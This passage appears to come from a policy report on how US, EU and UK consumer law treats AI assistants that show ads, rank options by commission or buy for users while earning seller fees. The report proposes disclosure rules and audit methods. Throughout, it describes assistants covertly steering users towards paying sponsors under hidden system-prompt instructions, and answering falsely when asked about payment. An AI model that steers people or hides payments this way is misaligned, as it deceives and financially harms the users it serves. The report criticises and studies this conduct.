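In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, general consumer law already prohibits businesses from presenting paid promotion as impartial advice, with no exemption for AI assistants. The law is clearest about labelled ads, fairly clear about rankings that sellers pay to influence, and least clear about AI agents that buy something for a user and earn a fee from the seller. The European Commission proposed a rule for such agents in November 2026, but it isn't law yet.

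Three cases show where the differences lie:

- The labelled ad: a cruise line pays for an ad, marked "Sponsored", below an assistant's answer about holidays.
- The hotel ranking: an online travel agency's assistant lists hotels partly by how much commission they pay, without telling the user.
- The paid purchase: a user tells an agent to book a cruise, and the company that runs the agent collects a fee from the cruise line without the user's knowledge.

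### The US test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained in a 1983 policy statement that a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. Consumers who are misled are interpreting it reasonably in the circumstances.
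3. The claim, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect a consumer's choice.

This test is easier to meet than the four conditions in section 6, which concern whether a hidden payment has misled a particular user. The FTC doesn't have to find a customer who booked the wrong hotel or prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

In the hotel ranking, the assistant might introduce its list with "These are the best hotels for your trip". A user could reasonably take this to mean that it chose the hotels for their location, price and quality. If commission also affected the order, the statement is a half-truth because it leaves out the fact that would correct this impression. Failure to disclose commission is harder to challenge if the company has said nothing that the commission would contradict, but an assistant that recommends something has nearly always implied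 a reason for its choice.

A company could argue that the payment was not material, citing the e-book experiment in section 6, in which labels had no statistically significant effect on people's choices. But the FTC needs to show only that the information was likely to matter, and it could point to evidence that labels lower trust. If the assistant had falsely denied taking commission, the FTC would presume that the denial was material because it was an express claim.

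### Paid rankings and endorsements in the United States

The FTC applied this test to hidden advertising long before chatbots sold ads. Under its 2015 policy on ads that don't look like ads, an ad is deceptive if its format misleads people about who is behind it, even if every claim about the product is true. An assistant therefore can't justify a hidden hotel promotion by showing that its description of the hotel is accurate.

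In 2013, FTC staff also wrote to search engines about paid results. They said consumers ordinarily expect unpaid results to be ordered by relevance, not payment, so search engines should clearly distinguish the paid ones. A search engine that answers a spoken request, such as one for a good Italian restaurant, should read the disclosure aloud. The letters are guidance, not binding law, but people now make very similar requests to AI assistants.

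The closest enforcement case concerned LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU told consumers that its rankings were objective and unaffected by payment. In a 2020 complaint, the FTC alleged that LendEDU sold higher positions to lenders. The company and its operators settled for $350,000, so no court ruled on the allegations.

An assistant that made the same promise while ranking hotels by commission would be in much the same position as LendEDU. An assistant that made no such promise would have a better defence, because the FTC would have to show that its answers implied impartiality. The 2013 letters suggest that the FTC could show this, but LendEDU's express promises made the case against it easier.

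Under the FTC's endorsement guides, an endorser must disclose a connection with the seller if the audience wouldn't expect it and it could affect how much weight they give the endorsement. The 2023 version defines an endorser as someone who is, or appears to be, an individual, group or institution, so the guides can cover computer-generated influencers. If a seller had paid for ChatGPT to call a product "my pick", that could arguably count as an endorsement. The company behind the assistant would have to disclose the payment, since the model can't be a defendant.

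A labelled ad is normally lawful under these rules if people notice and understand the label. Under the guides, a clear disclosure must be difficult to miss and, online, unavoidable. The small "Sponsored" link in Tang and colleagues' experiment would probably fail that standard, since only about half of the people shown it noticed it.

The paid purchase is harder to classify. If the agent chose the cruise because of the fee, the user was probably misled about how it would choose. If every cruise line paid the same 2% and the agent would have booked the same cruise without a fee, the company could argue that the payment was immaterial. It might also argue that users expect a free shopping service to earn something from sales. Both arguments would be weak if the company had advertised the agent as independent.

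Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so users can't sue under it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation. States have their own laws against deceptive practices, and many let consumers sue.

### New US rules and proposals on chatbots

A Utah law directly regulates ads in chatbots, but only in those used for mental health. Since May 2025, these chatbots may not advertise a specific product in a conversation unless they clearly identify the ad and disclose any agreement to promote the product. The law would cover a mental health chatbot's paid recommendation of a meditation app, but not a travel assistant's paid recommendation of a hotel. California's older law on bots addresses the use of a bot to sell something while misleading the buyer into thinking it is human, not undisclosed payment.

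On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on the accuracy of AI systems that dealt with political bias, not advertising. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, reported that the FTC warned AI companies they might break the law if their chatbots' answers reflected "ideological objectives". Companies that "alter or steer" answers to comply with state AI laws also risked deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026) emphasised that developers had not clearly disclosed the changes at issue.

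By the same reasoning, an undisclosed change that steers users towards a paying hotel should also be deceptive. It would be odd for the FTC to object to hidden steering for political reasons but accept it for money, since money is a much more traditional concern of consumer protection. However, this is an inference from a proposal about a different issue. Comments on the proposal were due by the end of July, according to Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026).

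Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argued on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. That objection has less force against a rule on hidden payments, because an official enforcing it would have to establish that a hotel paid and that the payment moved it up the list, not decide which hotel was best.

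Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill that would go further than disclosure by creating a federal registry of trusted AI agents and requiring them to operate like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Under the strict duty of loyalty described in section 3, the company behind an agent could keep the cruise line's fee only if the user gave informed consent.

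### Does a chatbot's answer count as search results in the EU?

The EU's main law on hidden advertising is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the directive covers misleading statements and omissions by any business that targets consumers in the EU, even if the business is based elsewhere. It therefore applies to American AI companies with European users.

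The directive also lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that they affected anyone's choice. Since May 2022, the list has included giving search results in response to a consumer's online query without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments made specifically for a higher ranking.

Ordinary commission doesn't necessarily count as payment for a higher ranking. Suppose two hotels both charge €200 a night. If both pay the travel agency 15%, it earns €30 a night from either, and neither has paid for a better position. If one pays 25% in return for a higher place on the list, it is paying an extra €20 a night for the ranking. EU legislators gave increased commission as an example of an indirect payment that businesses must disclose. Fees for being listed don't count unless their purpose is to raise the hotel's position.

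Whether the ban covers AI assistants depends on whether an answer in a chat counts as "search results". The hotel ranking probably does, because the user types a request and the assistant searches many hotels and returns a list. The directive defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, whatever technology the business uses to present them, so moving the list from a web page to a chat message shouldn't make the payment lawful.

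A general assistant that recommends one hotel in the middle of a long answer is less like a search engine, and the company could argue that it gave advice rather than results. It could also be argued that naming only one hotel gives it the greatest possible prominence, but neither reading is settled.

If the specific ban didn't apply, a regulator could still treat the undisclosed commission as a misleading omission. It would have to show that the missing information was likely to lead an average consumer to make a different decision, which the ban doesn't require.

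### What the Digital Services Act and the AI Act cover

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label every ad and tell the user on whose behalf it is shown, who paid for it and the main reasons they are seeing it. However, the act defines an online platform as a service that stores information supplied by its users and spreads it to the public, such as a social network. ChatGPT normally gives each answer to one person, so it doesn't fit the definition well.

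ChatGPT's web search might instead count as an online search engine. The act's strictest duties can apply to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search had about 120 million in the six months to September 2025. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls the act's application to AI agents uncertain. The European Commission was assessing the question, and two Italian authorities had already disagreed about it.

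If ChatGPT were classified as a very large search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI would have to publish an archive of its ads, including who paid for them, which would be useful to researchers. But the act's duty to label each ad applies to platforms, so this classification would not automatically require OpenAI to label ads in ChatGPT.

The EU's older e-Commerce Directive already requires online services to make commercial messages identifiable and to show on whose behalf they appear. The cruise line's ad therefore needs a label and the company's name however the Commission classifies ChatGPT.

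The AI Act requires companies to make sure people can tell they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark certain generated content. This transparency duty does not cover payments, so an assistant could announce that it is an AI and then recommend the hotel that pays most, without disclosing the payment. The act also bans some manipulative AI techniques, but only those that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and an overpriced hotel room would rarely meet that threshold.

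### The Digital Fairness Act proposed in November 2026

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states. The Commission intends to carry over the existing list of banned practices, so it would probably remain unclear whether a chat answer counts as search results. The act would cover booking sites, among other businesses, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026).

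For AI agents, the important part is Article 26. It covers software that can conclude contracts for a consumer without human intervention, as Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains. Before first using such an agent, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

- confirm every contract
- confirm only some contracts, such as those above a chosen price
- let the agent conclude contracts without confirmation.

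If the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a contract, or has any other conflict of interest involving the seller, the agent would have to override this choice, disclose the conflict, and wait for the consumer to confirm.

Suppose the couple allow an agent to book any suitable cruise for up to €4,000 without asking. If they pay for the agent by subscription and its provider takes nothing from cruise lines, the agent can book. If the chosen line would pay the provider 2%, the agent must tell the couple before booking, while they can still refuse, rather than in the booking confirmation. This would apply even if every line paid 2%, because the rule covers any payment, not just one for preferential treatment.

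Legal 500 calls this a duty of loyalty. The term is a little generous, since the duty is to disclose a conflict and ask permission, not to find the best cruise. It most resembles the English rule on fiduciaries' commissions in section 3. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that Christoph Busch, a law professor whose work the Commission drew on, sees the disclosure duty as a way to stop AI agents from becoming "double agents". Dolejš also cites the law firm Bristows, which thinks the definition could cover simple shopping software that follows fixed rules. An agent would still meet the definition if the user approved every purchase.

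Article 26 wouldn't cover an assistant that can only recommend hotels, though general rules on misleading omissions still would. It also excludes financial services, so it wouldn't cover an agent that arranged a loan in return for a fee from the lender. This exception is worrying because most models readily promoted payday lenders in Wu and colleagues' tests.

Another difficulty is that if an outside tool, such as a hotel-search tool, earns the commission and the agent's provider earns nothing, the provider might argue that it has no payment to disclose. A separate article bans conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, according to the summary in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). The ban might apply to a provider that deliberately moved its commissions to another company, but it is less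 likely to help when the provider doesn't know about the payment. The paper defers its analysis of how to protect consumers who use AI agents.

For widespread infringements across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that would be up to €600 million.

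None of this is binding yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Digitalregeln* that the whole act is expected to be binding by 2030 at the latest. Until then, the paid purchase falls under general rules written for human shoppers. According to Busch, neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act regulates AI buying agents.

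### The United Kingdom

The UK's consumer protection rules are now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose provisions on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. A business breaks the law if it leaves out material information and the omission is likely to change the average consumer's decision. The act also bans paid promotion disguised as editorial content.

The UK left the EU before the EU's ban on undisclosed paid rankings took effect, and the list of banned practices in the UK's 2024 act has no exact equivalent. A regulator would therefore probably treat the hotel ranking as a misleading omission. The Competition and Markets Authority obtained the hotel sites' 2019 undertakings (section 3) under similar earlier rules, so they are a useful precedent, though no court has tested them.

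The authority can now decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Previously, it had to go to court. Consumers' own rights are narrower, because they can seek compensation for misleading statements but generally not for omissions alone. A couple whose assistant never mentioned a commission would therefore have a weaker claim than a couple whose assistant said there was none.

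The labelled ad is straightforward in the UK, where both the law and the advertising industry's code require ads to be recognisable. The paid purchase raises the same question as in the United States, which is whether knowing about the fee would have been likely to change the user's decision. If the agent's provider had promised to act only for the user, it might also owe the fiduciary duties described in section 3, though *Hopcraft* shows that courts don't impose these lightly.

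The table compares the likely legal position in each place at the end of 2026.

| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ad | Lawful if the label is hard to miss | Lawful if users can identify the ad and the advertiser | Lawful if users can recognise it as an ad |
| Hotel ranking | Probably deceptive, especially if the assistant claims to be impartial | Banned if the answer counts as search results; otherwise probably a misleading omission | Probably a misleading omission |
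| Paid purchase | Unsettled; disclosure is probably necessary if the fee affects the choice | Unsettled; the proposed act would require disclosure and confirmation | Unsettled; depends on whether the fee is material |

### Developer, deployer or sponsor?

In all three jurisdictions, the deployer is the party most likely to be responsible for disclosure, because it offers the assistant to consumers and usually controls what they see. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts in the three jurisdictions, but it's hard to imagine their judges accepting that argument.

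A deployer may also be liable for a mistake that began with someone else. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised certain hotels as available only through it. The hotels had promised this but broke the agreement without the agency's knowledge. The EU's Court of Justice held that a misleading statement can be an unfair practice even if the business took professional care. A deployer could be in a similar position if an outside tool hides a commission and the assistant then assures the user that nobody paid. The case is less helpful when the assistant says nothing about payment, because it concerned a false statement.

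A developer that also deploys its model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has the deployer's responsibilities. It is much less clear when a developer is liable for an assistant that another company builds on its model. Under US law, a business can be liable for supplying others with the means to deceive. The FTC used this theory in 2024 against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, but set aside the order in December 2025 under new leadership. A developer therefore looks fairly safe from liability for now if its general-purpose model only follows a travel agency's hidden instruction, but not if it trained the model to prefer the developer's own paying sponsors.

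Under the FTC's endorsement guides, advertisers can also be liable when their endorsers fail to disclose payment. In the LendEDU case, though, the FTC pursued the website and its operators, not the lenders that had allegedly paid for higher positions. A hotel that pays extra commission and knows that the assistant hides it faces more legal risk than one that joins a programme it believes is labelled. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would require brands to ensure that the influencers they pay follow the disclosure rules, while Article 26 addresses businesses that offer AI agents to consumers.

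When an AI agent makes a bad purchase, EU law gives little guidance on how to divide the loss between the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller, according to *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a paper by Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE. If a hidden fee led the agent to book the wrong cruise, the couple might have a good complaint about the missing disclosure and still not know who had to refund them.

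In 2026, a US federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. On the evidence before it, the court treated the user who directs the agent as the one accessing Amazon's computers. The court was applying a computer-access law, so its ruling doesn't establish that Perplexity owes its users a fiduciary duty of loyalty or must tell them about fees from sellers.

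### Steering without a payment

A law that requires companies to disclose payments can't reveal a bias that nobody paid for. Zac and Gal gave 265 people €15 each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep what they didn't spend. People who used a chatbot spent more than those who used ordinary search, but didn't choose better-rated products. The effect was largest, at more than €1, when the researchers told the chatbot to steer people towards expensive items, but ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini also increased spending. The chatbots tended to recommend well-known brands, which often cost more.

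Zac and Gal argue that consumer law focuses on false claims, omissions and recognisable ads, while chatbots influence people through which products they mention and how they describe them. A regulator could still call deliberate steering unfair. But if a model favours famous brands only because of its training data, its developer has no sponsor to disclose.

A company can also profit without an outside payment by favouring its own products. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which protects fair competition between services, restricts this for a few very large companies. In July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €890 million in two decisions, one of which found that it had unlawfully favoured its own services, including hotel results, in Google Search, according to Sorainen's *European legal update* (2026). The Act would not cover a smaller travel company whose assistant quietly put the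 company's own hotels first, though this could still count as misleading customers under ordinary consumer law.

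## What should a disclosure rule for AI assistants say?

A disclosure rule should require the company that offers an AI assistant to tell users, before they choose, which options earn it more money than others. It should also require truthful answers to questions about payment, and the user's approval before an agent buys anything that earns a commission for a business behind the agent. Regulators would need a way to check compliance, which should be easier with an AI assistant than it was with a travel agent on the telephone. Not everyone agrees that disclosure is the right policy.

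### Five positions

Some writers want companies to disclose every payment that could affect an answer. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* asks whether an assistant recommends a hotel chain because the chain suits the user or because the AI company gets a kickback, and suggests that governments require disclosure of paid endorsements. Companies could then keep earning money from sellers, and users could decide how much the payments mattered. But disclosure only helps users who notice and understand it, and it sometimes leads them to worse decisions (section 7). If nearly every answer carried a label, many people would stop reading the labels.

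OpenAI considers ads acceptable if they are labeled and stay out of the answer. The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* quotes Sam Altman's promise that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you". Altman also gave the best argument for the policy, which is that many people want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay for it. The main objection is that users have to trust the company to keep ads from influencing answers. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, points out that OpenAI says its advertising principles guide its approach but doesn't commit to following them.

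Anthropic refuses advertisers' money for Claude. A company that takes nothing from sellers has no financial reason to prefer one hotel to another. But Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) raises the question of how AI companies will pay for expensive infrastructure without ads. Anthropic relies heavily on business customers, which not every company can do. Anthropic could also change its policy, although *Claude is a space to think* promises to explain the reasons if it does. The policy also covers only Claude itself. Anthropic's *Claude for commerce* offers retailers a blueprint for their own shopping assistants and advertises "bigger baskets", and those retailers can make their own deals with sellers.

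A legal duty of loyalty would go further than disclosure. Owens and Law (2026), in *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*, argue that an agent booking a holiday should have to find the cheapest flight that meets the user's criteria, not the one that pays its developer the biggest kickback. Such a duty could also cover a retailer's own assistant if it steers shoppers without payment from an outside seller. Owens and Law report that Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used its assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't. That may be because heavy spenders are more likely to use Sparky, but a retailer clearly gains if its assistant sells more.

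Critics usually object that a duty of loyalty is too vague to apply to AI. Owens and Law reply that companies shouldn't release agents if they can't ensure that those agents act in good faith. That is a good answer to companies that cite complexity, but a judge would still have to decide what loyalty requires when a user wants a hotel that is cheap, quiet and central and no hotel is all three.

It is also unclear which assistants the duty would cover. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that the duty arises when a company designs an assistant to present itself as acting for the user, and the user reasonably relies on that. This would cover a general assistant that someone has used for months, but it might not cover a hotel website's chatbot that someone uses once, even though the chatbot could bias a booking just as much.

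The last option is to rely on competition, as US regulators did with travel agencies' overrides in 2004. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop on a trustmark that would help consumers recognise loyal agents. Participants disagreed about whether loyalty means avoiding harm or actively advancing the user's interests, and about who should certify it. *Just Ask for a Table* presents price-comparison sites as another protection, but not for people in financial distress whose assistant suggests a payday loan. Competition discourages biased advice only if users can detect it, and hidden payments make that difficult.

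A disclosure rule is compatible with most of these positions. A company that refused sellers' money would have almost nothing to disclose, and one with a duty of loyalty would still need to know what to tell users in order to get their informed consent.

### Where the travel comparison holds and where it breaks

AI assistants that take commissions have the same basic conflict of interest as travel agents. Sellers pay the business that gives the advice, some pay more than others, and the customer sees neither the payments nor the rejected options. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) also criticizes shopping agents for returning a short list without showing the products they dropped.

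The biggest difference between travel agents and AI assistants is scale. A travel agent who advises 10 couples a week and steers one in ten towards a higher-paying cruise line steers about 50 couples a year. If an AI assistant handles a million hotel requests a month and a sponsor instruction changes 1% of its recommendations, it steers 10,000 users a month. Agency managers in the 1990s had to keep reminding employees to sell the preferred airline, whereas a company that deploys an assistant can change every conversation at once by editing one sentence in its instructions. A regulator could have that sentence removed just as quickly.

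An assistant can also adapt its wording to each user, as good travel agents do, but unlike them it can test hundreds of phrasings and keep the ones that sell best. Some of the models in section 5 treated richer and poorer users very differently, so an inspector who posed as one kind of customer might miss steering aimed at another.

An AI agent that buys without showing the customer the options removes a safeguard that travel customers normally had. The couple in section 1 at least heard the name of the cruise line before they paid and could ask about others.

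An AI assistant's choices are much easier to investigate than those a travel agent made over the telephone, which left no record. A deployer can log the user's request, its own instructions, the options its tools returned and the final answer. It can then rerun the request with one thing changed.

The log should include the exact model version, because developers update and withdraw models. *Just Ask for a Table* had access to only two of the four OpenAI models in the original flight study, and it reports a suspicion that one of the two, GPT-4o, had changed since then.

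### Who must disclose, and which payments count?

The deployer should have the main duty to disclose because it usually controls what the user sees, but another business may receive the money. For example, a travel website might build its assistant on another company's model and connect it to an outside hotel-search tool whose operator earns the commission. Each of the three businesses could then say that another was responsible. Candelon and colleagues discuss this problem, which two of them call "functional innocence", and argue that someone must be named as answerable for the system.

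A rule can hold the deployer responsible without excusing the other companies involved. Lange argues that a company's duties should depend on what it controls, so a developer that trained a model to favour sponsors would be responsible for that even if another company offered the assistant. Any business that takes a payment should have to give the deployer the details. If a tool supplies no information about payments, the deployer should have to tell users that it doesn't know whether anyone was paid. The rule should also take precedence over confidentiality clauses that prevent disclosure to users, because similar clauses helped keep airline overrides secret.

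A rule should cover anything of value that a business receives because an assistant shows, recommends or sells a product. It could start from the model law in *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), which defines an advertisement as promotion displayed in exchange for money or anything else of value, including access to data. That definition would cover a hotel that gave the assistant's provider data about its guests instead of cash.

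However, the definition counts only exchanges between the chatbot's provider and the brand. It might miss a commission that goes to the operator of an outside tool, and it wouldn't cover a travel company that favours its own hotels. The bill would ban companies from using people's chats to choose or customise ads, which would rule out OpenAI's current method of matching ads to conversations, but it doesn't require companies to disclose payments. According to Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House*, legislators have introduced versions in Congress and seven states. Giella's *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (2026) reported that New Jersey's version was still in committee in November.

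*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes a broader test based on whether a reasonable person would consider the assistant compromised by its ownership, financial interests or political incentives. The test would cover a company's own hotels, but businesses could keep disputing what a reasonable person would think. A simpler rule would list the common cases, such as commissions, overrides, referral fees and a company's own products, and apply Erickson's test to anything else.

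A rule that is too broad would fill answers with labels. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026) suggests relying on clear signals, such as affiliate codes in links, and showing a label only when the source with those signals is part of the evidence for an answer. Even then, an honest hotel review with an affiliate link could trigger a label although the assistant's provider earned nothing. The label should distinguish "we earn money if you book" from "a website we used earns money if you book".

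### A sample disclosure for two hotels

Suppose an assistant compares two hotels for a three-night stay, and each charges $200 a night. The Station Hotel pays the deployer 10% commission, or $60. The Harbour Hotel pays 18%, or $108. The assistant recommends the Harbour. The deployer could disclose nothing, or it could disclose that it earns a commission, the amount of that commission, or the difference between the two hotels' commissions.

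| Version | What the user reads | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | "I recommend the Harbour Hotel." | Nothing about the commission |
| Existence | "We earn commission on hotel bookings." | Hotels pay the company, but perhaps all at the same rate |
| Amount | "We earn $108 if you book the Harbour." | The size of one payment, but not whether the Station pays less |
| Difference | "We earn $108 if you book the Harbour and $60 if you book the Station. You pay $600 at either." | The company earns $48 more if the user follows its advice |

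If the assistant discloses only that commissions exist, the user can't tell which recommendation to doubt. The Inspector General's 1999 proposal had the same weakness. Disclosing only the amount could make the user think that booking direct would save $108, much as borrowers misread the mortgage forms in section 7. Disclosing the difference in commissions shows the user that the company has a reason to prefer the Harbour.

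The notice should give the commission as an amount of money, not just a percentage. If the Station charged $400 a night, its 10% commission would be $40 a night, more than the $36 from the Harbour.

The user also needs to know whether the commission affected the recommendation. If it did, a full notice could read:

> We earn $108 if you book the Harbour Hotel and $60 if you book the Station Hotel. You pay $600 at either. Commission affects how we rank hotels. You can see the ranking without commission.

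The last sentence of the notice would be a link to a list that ignored commissions. Users would no longer have to guess how much to discount the advice, which people do badly. For a longer list of hotels, the notice could show the range of commissions and where the recommended hotel falls in it. If the deployer also earned an override, the notice could add, "This chain pays us a bonus if we sell enough rooms this year."

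Companies might object that exact figures would reveal confidential contracts to their competitors. A reasonable compromise would be for the assistant to say that the Harbour pays "almost twice as much" commission as the Station. This hides the exact rates but still shows the user which recommendation earns the company more.

Regulators should test a disclosure's wording before they require it. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* recommends experiments that vary a label's wording and position and measure whether users understand the label, trust the answer appropriately and look for alternatives. *LLMAdBench* has a suitable basic design, which keeps the answer and the ad the same while changing the ad's position and label. But it measures which version people prefer, and people may prefer a label they barely notice.

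### When should the user see it?

The user should see the notice next to the recommendation, before choosing. Erickson suggests putting it at the top of the message. A statement in the terms of service comes too early for users to connect it with a particular hotel, and one in the booking confirmation comes too late. The app, rather than the model, should display the notice, because a model might leave it out of its answer.

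A notice next to the recommendation may come too late if the sponsorship has already influenced the assistant's questions. In Li's experiment, a one-sided question was enough to change which product the shopper ended up with. A short notice when the user first asks for a hotel, followed by the details next to the recommendation, would address this with little added burden.

An assistant should also have to answer truthfully when a user asks whether anyone is paying for its recommendations. Similarly, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* would require a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot. The notice would appear before the conversation starts, every hour after that, and each time the user asks whether the chatbot is a real person.

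If the user asks, "Do you get paid if I book this?", the assistant should say that the company earns $108 from the Harbour and $60 from the Station. It shouldn't be allowed to answer, "No, I'm an AI." The app should take the commission figures from the deployer's records rather than let the model generate them. If the records are incomplete, the assistant should say so. A confidentiality instruction in the system prompt shouldn't excuse a false answer or a refusal to say which hotel pays more.

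### When an agent buys without showing options

When an agent books a hotel by itself, it doesn't show the user a recommendation, so there is nothing to put a notice beside. The EU's proposed Article 26 (section 8) would make the agent stop, disclose the conflict and wait for confirmation. A general rule should require the same, and the request for confirmation should include at least one good alternative. If the agent asks only "Book the Harbour for $600? We earn $108", users learn about the commission, but they can't judge the choice without knowing that the Station costs the same.

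Many people would find these requests annoying, since they used an agent to avoid making the decision. Some would approve everything without reading it. The rule could reduce both problems by letting an agent buy without confirmation if its provider and the tools it uses take nothing from the seller, or if they pass the whole commission on to the user, as some corporate travel agencies already do for their clients. This exemption would also reward companies for refusing the money, and in section 7 disclosure worked best when advisers could refuse it.

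Secret instructions are harder to justify for an agent that spends a user's money than for one that only gives advice. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that a deployer's secret system prompt could breach the duty of loyalty that human agents owe under agency law. On this view, the user is harmed by not getting the full benefit of the agent's work, even if the agent books a pleasant hotel.

### Running the same request with and without the sponsor

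Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference that an intervention, such as a payment, makes to the chance of a recommendation:

influence = chance of recommending the product with the intervention − chance without it

An auditor can estimate the effect of a sponsor instruction by running the same request many times with the instruction in the system prompt and many times without it. These results are invented.

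| System prompt | Runs | Recommended the Harbour | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sponsor instruction | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| With the sponsor instruction | 400 | 200 | 50% |

The instruction raised the rate by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. It caused a net 80 of the 200 recommendations in the second row. The other 120 would have happened anyway, so the auditor can't conclude from a single recommendation that the payment caused it.

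Detecting smaller effects takes much larger tests. To have a good chance of detecting an increase from 30% to 31%, the auditor would need about 33,000 runs of each kind. A computer can send that many requests to an assistant, though nobody could make that many calls to travel agents.

The auditor should also make the Station the sponsor in some runs, in case the extra sentence in the prompt changes the answers for reasons unrelated to sponsorship. Li took this precaution by testing each pair of products twice, with a different sponsor each time. The requests should come from different kinds of users, since an average can hide steering that affects only some users.

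Outsiders normally can't edit a deployer's system prompt, so the rule would have to require deployers to give auditors a test version in which they could switch the instruction off. This test wouldn't reveal a preference that a developer had trained into the model, because the bias would be present whether the instruction was on or off. To detect that bias, auditors would need to compare the model with a version from before that training.

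Scoring mistakes can ruin an audit even if the runs are sound. An early measurement for *Just Ask for a Table* put the sponsored-recommendation rate at 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%. The model judging the answers had run out of space before giving its verdicts. Another test found hidden sponsorship in only 3% of replies because the judge had read the word "sponsoring" in the assistant's private reasoning, which users never saw. Auditors should save every reply and publish their scoring method so that others can check the results.

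### Why framing and omission are harder to detect

Qiu and Mei divide commercial influence into four levels, which generally become harder to detect. The hotel examples here are invented.

| Level | Example | What an auditor would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Product advertising | The assistant names the Harbour Hotel because it pays | How often each hotel appears |
| Content framing | It praises the harbour district, where the sponsor owns most of the hotels | Which places and features the answers emphasise |
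| Behavioural redirection | It searches only the booking site that pays it | Which links, tools and next steps it chooses |
| Preference shaping | Over many months, it teaches a user to regard one chain as the natural choice | How the user's preferences change over time |

Software can count product mentions and a label can point to them, but framing can help a sponsor without naming it. Suppose an assistant suggests a cruise in 40% of conversations about holidays and names one cruise line in half of those, so that the line appears in 20% of all the conversations. Cruise lines then jointly pay to have cruises suggested more often, and the share rises from 40% to 60%. The line now appears in 30% of the conversations, but an auditor who tested only requests for cruises would find no change, because the assistant still names the line in half of its cruise suggestions.

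Auditors also need to know what an unbiased answer would look like. A model may suggest more cruises because its training data contain a lot of cruise reviews, and its answers could look the same as if someone had paid. To separate the two explanations, auditors need to be able to switch off the payment and compare the answers with and without it.

Omission is even harder to detect because the evidence is missing from the answer. Li shows this with two shoppers who truthfully give the same reply to the headphone question in section 5. Both care more about comfort than battery life, but one cares most about comfort and the other about the rival product's strength. They get the same recommendation, which suits only the first. An auditor who read both conversations couldn't tell the shoppers apart.

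An AI agent's choice of tool can leave out many products at once. An ordinary search page may still list a hotel that pays nothing, though near the bottom. But if an agent searches only one booking site, it can't recommend a hotel that isn't on that site, however well it ranks the results. Logs should therefore record which tools the agent could have used, as well as the one it chose.

### Why audits need the consumer product

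Auditors can reach many models through a developer interface, which lets software send requests directly. This is convenient for large tests because auditors can choose the model and settings. But consumers use an app or website, which may have a different model, system prompt, search system and set of commercial partners. An audit of the developer interface could miss a sponsor instruction that exists only in the consumer product.

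Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to both versions of ChatGPT less than a second apart. In 61% of the pairs of answers, the two versions had no source websites in common, compared with 43% for Gemini. The researchers couldn't say whether the models, the search systems or something else caused the differences, but results from one version don't describe the other.

When the researchers repeated a question in the consumer version of ChatGPT, on average only 18% of the products named in either answer appeared in both. The figure was 29% for Gemini. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because they counted different names for the same product as different products. Even so, a hotel missing from one answer might easily appear in the next, so auditors have to look for omissions across many runs.

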